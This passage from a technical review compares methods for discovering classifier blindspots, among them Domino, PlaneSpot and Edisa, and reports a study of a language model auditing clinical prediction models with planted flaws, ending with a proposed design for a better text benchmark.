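Plumb and colleagues compared Spotlight and Domino with two other methods. Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a separate image model. PlaneSpot, their own method, compresses the classifier's last-layer embeddings to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the result.

Another test used photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The task was to detect an animal, and the planted blindspots were groups such as photographs of zebras, or of elephants with people.

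| Method | Shapes: discovery rate | Shapes: false discovery rate | Photographs: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude every classifier for which a method found no blindspots. There is no false discovery rate for the photographs because those classifiers probably had natural blindspots as well as planted ones, so a candidate that matched no planted blindspot might still be real.

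Discovery rates fell sharply on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.5 there. They also discarded 25 of the 90 classifiers because these hadn't learned all the intended blindspots. A method that finds most planted blindspots in drawings of squares may therefore find fewer than half in ordinary photographs.

On both kinds of picture, the methods did worse when a classifier had more blindspots, and often merged several into one candidate. Many earlier tests had planted only one, so their results were probably too optimistic. Most methods also had more trouble with blindspots defined by more features. Two values of the Spotlight's minimum-size setting gave nearly the same average result, but one was much better for blindspots of a particular specificity. A developer can't tune such a setting on a real model without already knowing the model's blindspots.

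The Spotlight beat Domino on shapes but lost to it on photographs. Domino's use of CLIP embeddings, which suit photographs better, explains part of the reversal. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also found that Domino did much better than the Spotlight on four other image datasets. It matched each known blindspot to the returned slice whose ten most typical pictures included the most from that blindspot. For ordinary image classifiers, an average of 44% to 75% of those ten pictures came from the blindspot with Domino, compared with 0% to 25% with the Spotlight.

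The ten most typical members of a slice can misrepresent the rest and make a discovery method look much better than it is. In a dataset of birds on unusual backgrounds, 53% of the top ten pictures in Domino's matched slices came from the known blindspots, but only 5% of all the pictures in those slices did.

### DEIM, a benchmark for text

Hua and colleagues tested their method, Edisa, on a text benchmark called DEIM. It covers nine datasets: one on grammar, two on sentiment, three on relations between pairs of texts, and three of online comments about gender, race and religion, labelled for toxicity. They trained three classifiers on each dataset: BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, ELECTRA.

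In the main test, a method learns from labelled examples and then flags unlabelled texts that it predicts the classifier will get wrong. The score is the share of flagged texts that the classifier got wrong. For comparison, Hua and colleagues selected as many texts as Edisa had flagged, either those on which the classifier was least confident or a random sample.

| Average share of chosen texts that were errors | Edisa | Domino | Least confident | Random |
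|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 54% | 38% | 49% | 18% |

(For ELECTRA, the paper prints averages of 51% for Edisa and 47% for low confidence, but the nine results it lists average 54% and 49%.)

Domino did no better than picking the least confident answers, although the comparison is rough because it flagged a different number of texts. Edisa's 12-point lead for BERT comes mostly from the toxicity datasets, where it averages 26 points. On the other six datasets the lead averages about 5 points, and on MNLI it is 0.2 points.

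Hua and colleagues tested how much of Edisa's lead over the low-confidence baseline comes from grouping similar texts. On two datasets, they ran a version of Edisa that used the classifier's confidence but no embeddings. It still beat the baseline by about 4 points, because the least confident answers aren't always the most error-prone. The full version beat the baseline by 8 points on CoLA, the grammar dataset, and 7 on QNLI, so information about which texts are similar added only 3 or 4 points beyond confidence alone. The QNLI result is more reliable because it is based on 313 texts, while the 8 points on CoLA amount to just three more errors among 38 sentences.

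Edisa also missed most of BERT's errors. It flagged 24 of them, but BERT misclassified about 22% of random CoLA sentences, which suggests that it made around 230 errors on the 1,043 test sentences.

The practical benefit depends on the classifier. Hua and colleagues had BERT decline to answer on the texts that Edisa predicted it was most likely to misclassify. BERT's accuracy on the remaining texts rose by an average of 4.0 points, 2.1 points more than when it declined its least confident answers. For ELECTRA, accuracy rose by 1.2 points, only 0.05 points more than when using confidence. Hua and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA made too few errors for Edisa to learn from. If so, the method may help least with the most accurate classifiers.

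This test counts individual errors, so a method could do well without grouping them into meaningful slices. Hua and colleagues also tested the groups. For a feature such as negation, they collected the misclassified texts that had that feature, mixed them with random texts, and measured how many of the collected errors each method put into error slices. Averaged over all the datasets, F1 was 29 out of 100 for Edisa and 28 for Domino.

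That one-point difference is weak evidence of which method is better, and the scores are hard to interpret. According to the paper, each mixture contains equal numbers of collected errors and random texts. A method that put every text into an error slice would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 67. On the comments about gender, Domino had 52% precision, 99% recall and an F1 of 68, hardly better than flagging everything. On most of the other datasets, precision was below 10%, which is hard to reconcile with a mixture that is half errors.

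Hua and colleagues did not plant anything in the classifier either. They chose errors that share a feature, but BERT might be just as accurate on texts with negation as on texts without it.

### What people conclude from the slices

Johnson and colleagues tested the conclusions that people drew, so they didn't need a list of true blindspots. They trained an image classifier on COCO without planting any blindspots, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. As a control, they built slices from random errors.

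Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices, 20 pictures at a time. For each slice, they described a group of pictures on which they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for pictures that fitted each description, including ones the model had got right. They found enough to check 136 hypotheses, and counted one as correct if the gap was more than 20 points.

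By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% in the control, where people looked at unsorted random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the control was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had the highest discovery rate for planted blindspots but showed no clear advantage over the control on natural ones.

Participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than the random errors, and more of the pictures fitted their descriptions (about 13 out of 20, against 9). But the number of pictures that fitted a description had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from the two methods.

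People also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three participants described each of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three described the same group for only a quarter of the slices, including one they described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30%, each participant described a different group.

### Why a slice of errors misrepresents its group

Johnson and colleagues think coherent slices can mislead because discovery methods tend to select errors and may leave out many inputs from the same group that the model classifies correctly, as with the zebras pictured with people.

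A short calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Let e be the model's error rate on the whole group. Suppose the method includes each misclassified member with probability a and each correctly classified member with probability b. The error rate within the slice is then

$$e_{\text{slice}}=\frac{a\,e}{a\,e+b\,(1-e)}$$

Suppose the classifier gets 8% of 600 reviews of film sequels wrong, the same as its overall error rate. A method that selects 80% of those errors and 2% of the correct answers would return a slice of about 38 errors and 11 correct answers. The slice would have an error rate of 78%, and every review in it would be about a sequel. A developer could easily conclude that the classifier is bad at reviews of sequels, when it is no worse on them than on other reviews.

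SpotCheck can't reveal this problem. Its classifiers get nearly every member of a blindspot wrong, so e is close to 1 and the slice's error rate is close to 1 for any a and b. They also make very few errors elsewhere that could throw off a method's results. Negated praise is a much harder target because the classifier gets 80% of it right, against 92% overall, and makes most of its errors on other inputs.

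### A language model as auditor

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find flaws planted in models that predict stroke patients' risk of death or dependency. These models take 25 recorded variables, such as age and blood pressure, as input rather than text.

Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large trial and made three flawed copies of each. The first copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, the second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary value. The subgroup flaw lowered the log-odds by 1, which would turn a risk of 50% into about 27%. GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could get a model's prediction for any patient it made up, but it couldn't inspect the model's internals and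 wasn't told which models had flaws.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), including all 24 runs with a subgroup flaw. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 flawed models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. All three misses involved the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 models.

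GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that the researchers had fixed beforehand, although they had expected at most 10% to fail. In 63% of the failed reports, the effect existed but was too small to pass, and in another 12% it held for some patients. The remaining failures, 15% of all checkable reports, described something that the researchers couldn't find in the model.

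The runs on clean models best show what an audit would look like when nothing is seriously wrong. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of these 24 runs, but the first problem on its list passed the check in only six. In the runs on flawed models, it almost always put the planted flaw first. A developer can therefore use the order of the list to find a serious flaw if one exists, but not to determine whether one exists.

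The 96% probably overstates what an auditor could do without help. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and the flaws were large. The task also differs from looking for blindspots, because GPT-6 Astra looked for implausible predictions and had no record of which predictions were wrong.

### How far this applies to text

The distortion from selecting errors should affect text as much as images, because the formula depends only on which inputs a method includes. Merged blindspots and disagreements between readers also seem likely with text, where readers can't take in 20 examples at a glance.

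The discovery rates and rankings are much less likely to carry over to text. Changing from drawings to photographs cut PlaneSpot's discovery rate from 88% to 48% and reversed the ranking of Domino and the Spotlight. Domino's success with images also depends partly on CLIP, and Domino did poorly on most of the text datasets in DEIM.

Direct evidence from language models is limited. In a 2025 study, Zeng and colleagues chose weaknesses for a hypothetical model and described them in words, such as a type of mathematics. They then generated random scores for the model, making lower scores more likely on questions that involved a weakness. They judged each discovery method by how far the questions under its reported weaknesses overlapped with the questions under the chosen ones. Their own method, EvalTree, did better than two earlier methods on a set of mathematics problems and a set of real user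 requests.

Planting weaknesses tests whether a method can recover a pattern from a list of marks. But every planted weakness had a name, and a language model decided which questions belonged to it. This setup favours methods that also describe weaknesses in words. A real model's errors may not fall into such neat categories.

Other experiments on text don't show how often a method would find a weakness like negated praise in a current language model. Zhang and colleagues started from slices that people had already defined, DISCO's planted phrases were fixed strings of words, and Lippmann and colleagues tested a repair method rather than a search method.

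### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would plant moderate blindspots in text classifiers, including general-purpose models that classify from a prompt. Wrong training labels are a poor way to plant them. If only 20% of the labels on negated praise were wrong at random, a good classifier would still learn the majority label and might have no blindspot.

Liu and Yang's approach of altering the output would work better. Suppose a sentiment classifier has accuracy a on a slice, and a program reverses its answer on a random share r of the slice's reviews. The new accuracy is

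$$a'=a-(2a-1)\,r$$

To lower accuracy from 92% to 80%, the program would reverse about 14% of the answers. Reversing answers works even for commercial models that only the company can retrain. But it leaves no trace in the classifier's embeddings, whereas a natural weakness might, so the test should also include classifiers trained without certain kinds of text. The researchers would have to measure the gaps in those classifiers, because leaving out the text may not produce the intended weakness.

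The planted slices should vary in size, severity, and the feature their inputs share. Some could depend on a single word, others on a meaning that people express in many ways. Some classifiers should have several planted blindspots and others none. About 100 independent blindspots would be enough to estimate a discovery rate to within roughly 10 percentage points.

Each method would have to return a rule or program that can select new texts without using their labels or whether the classifier was right. The researchers would then measure the classifier's accuracy on all the selected texts, so a method couldn't succeed just by collecting errors. They should run the same test on simple alternatives, such as searching for single words or grouping the texts on which the classifier is least confident, because a complicated method is worth using only if it beats them.

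Planted blindspots may still differ from natural ones, so the researchers should also run every method on unaltered classifiers and check each candidate on fresh texts, labelled by people who can't see the classifier's answers. The share of candidates confirmed would show how far to trust a method's reports. Pooling the confirmed blindspots from all the methods would also give a minimum for how many each one misses. If the pool contained 20 distinct blindspots and one method had found eight of them, that method missed at least 12.
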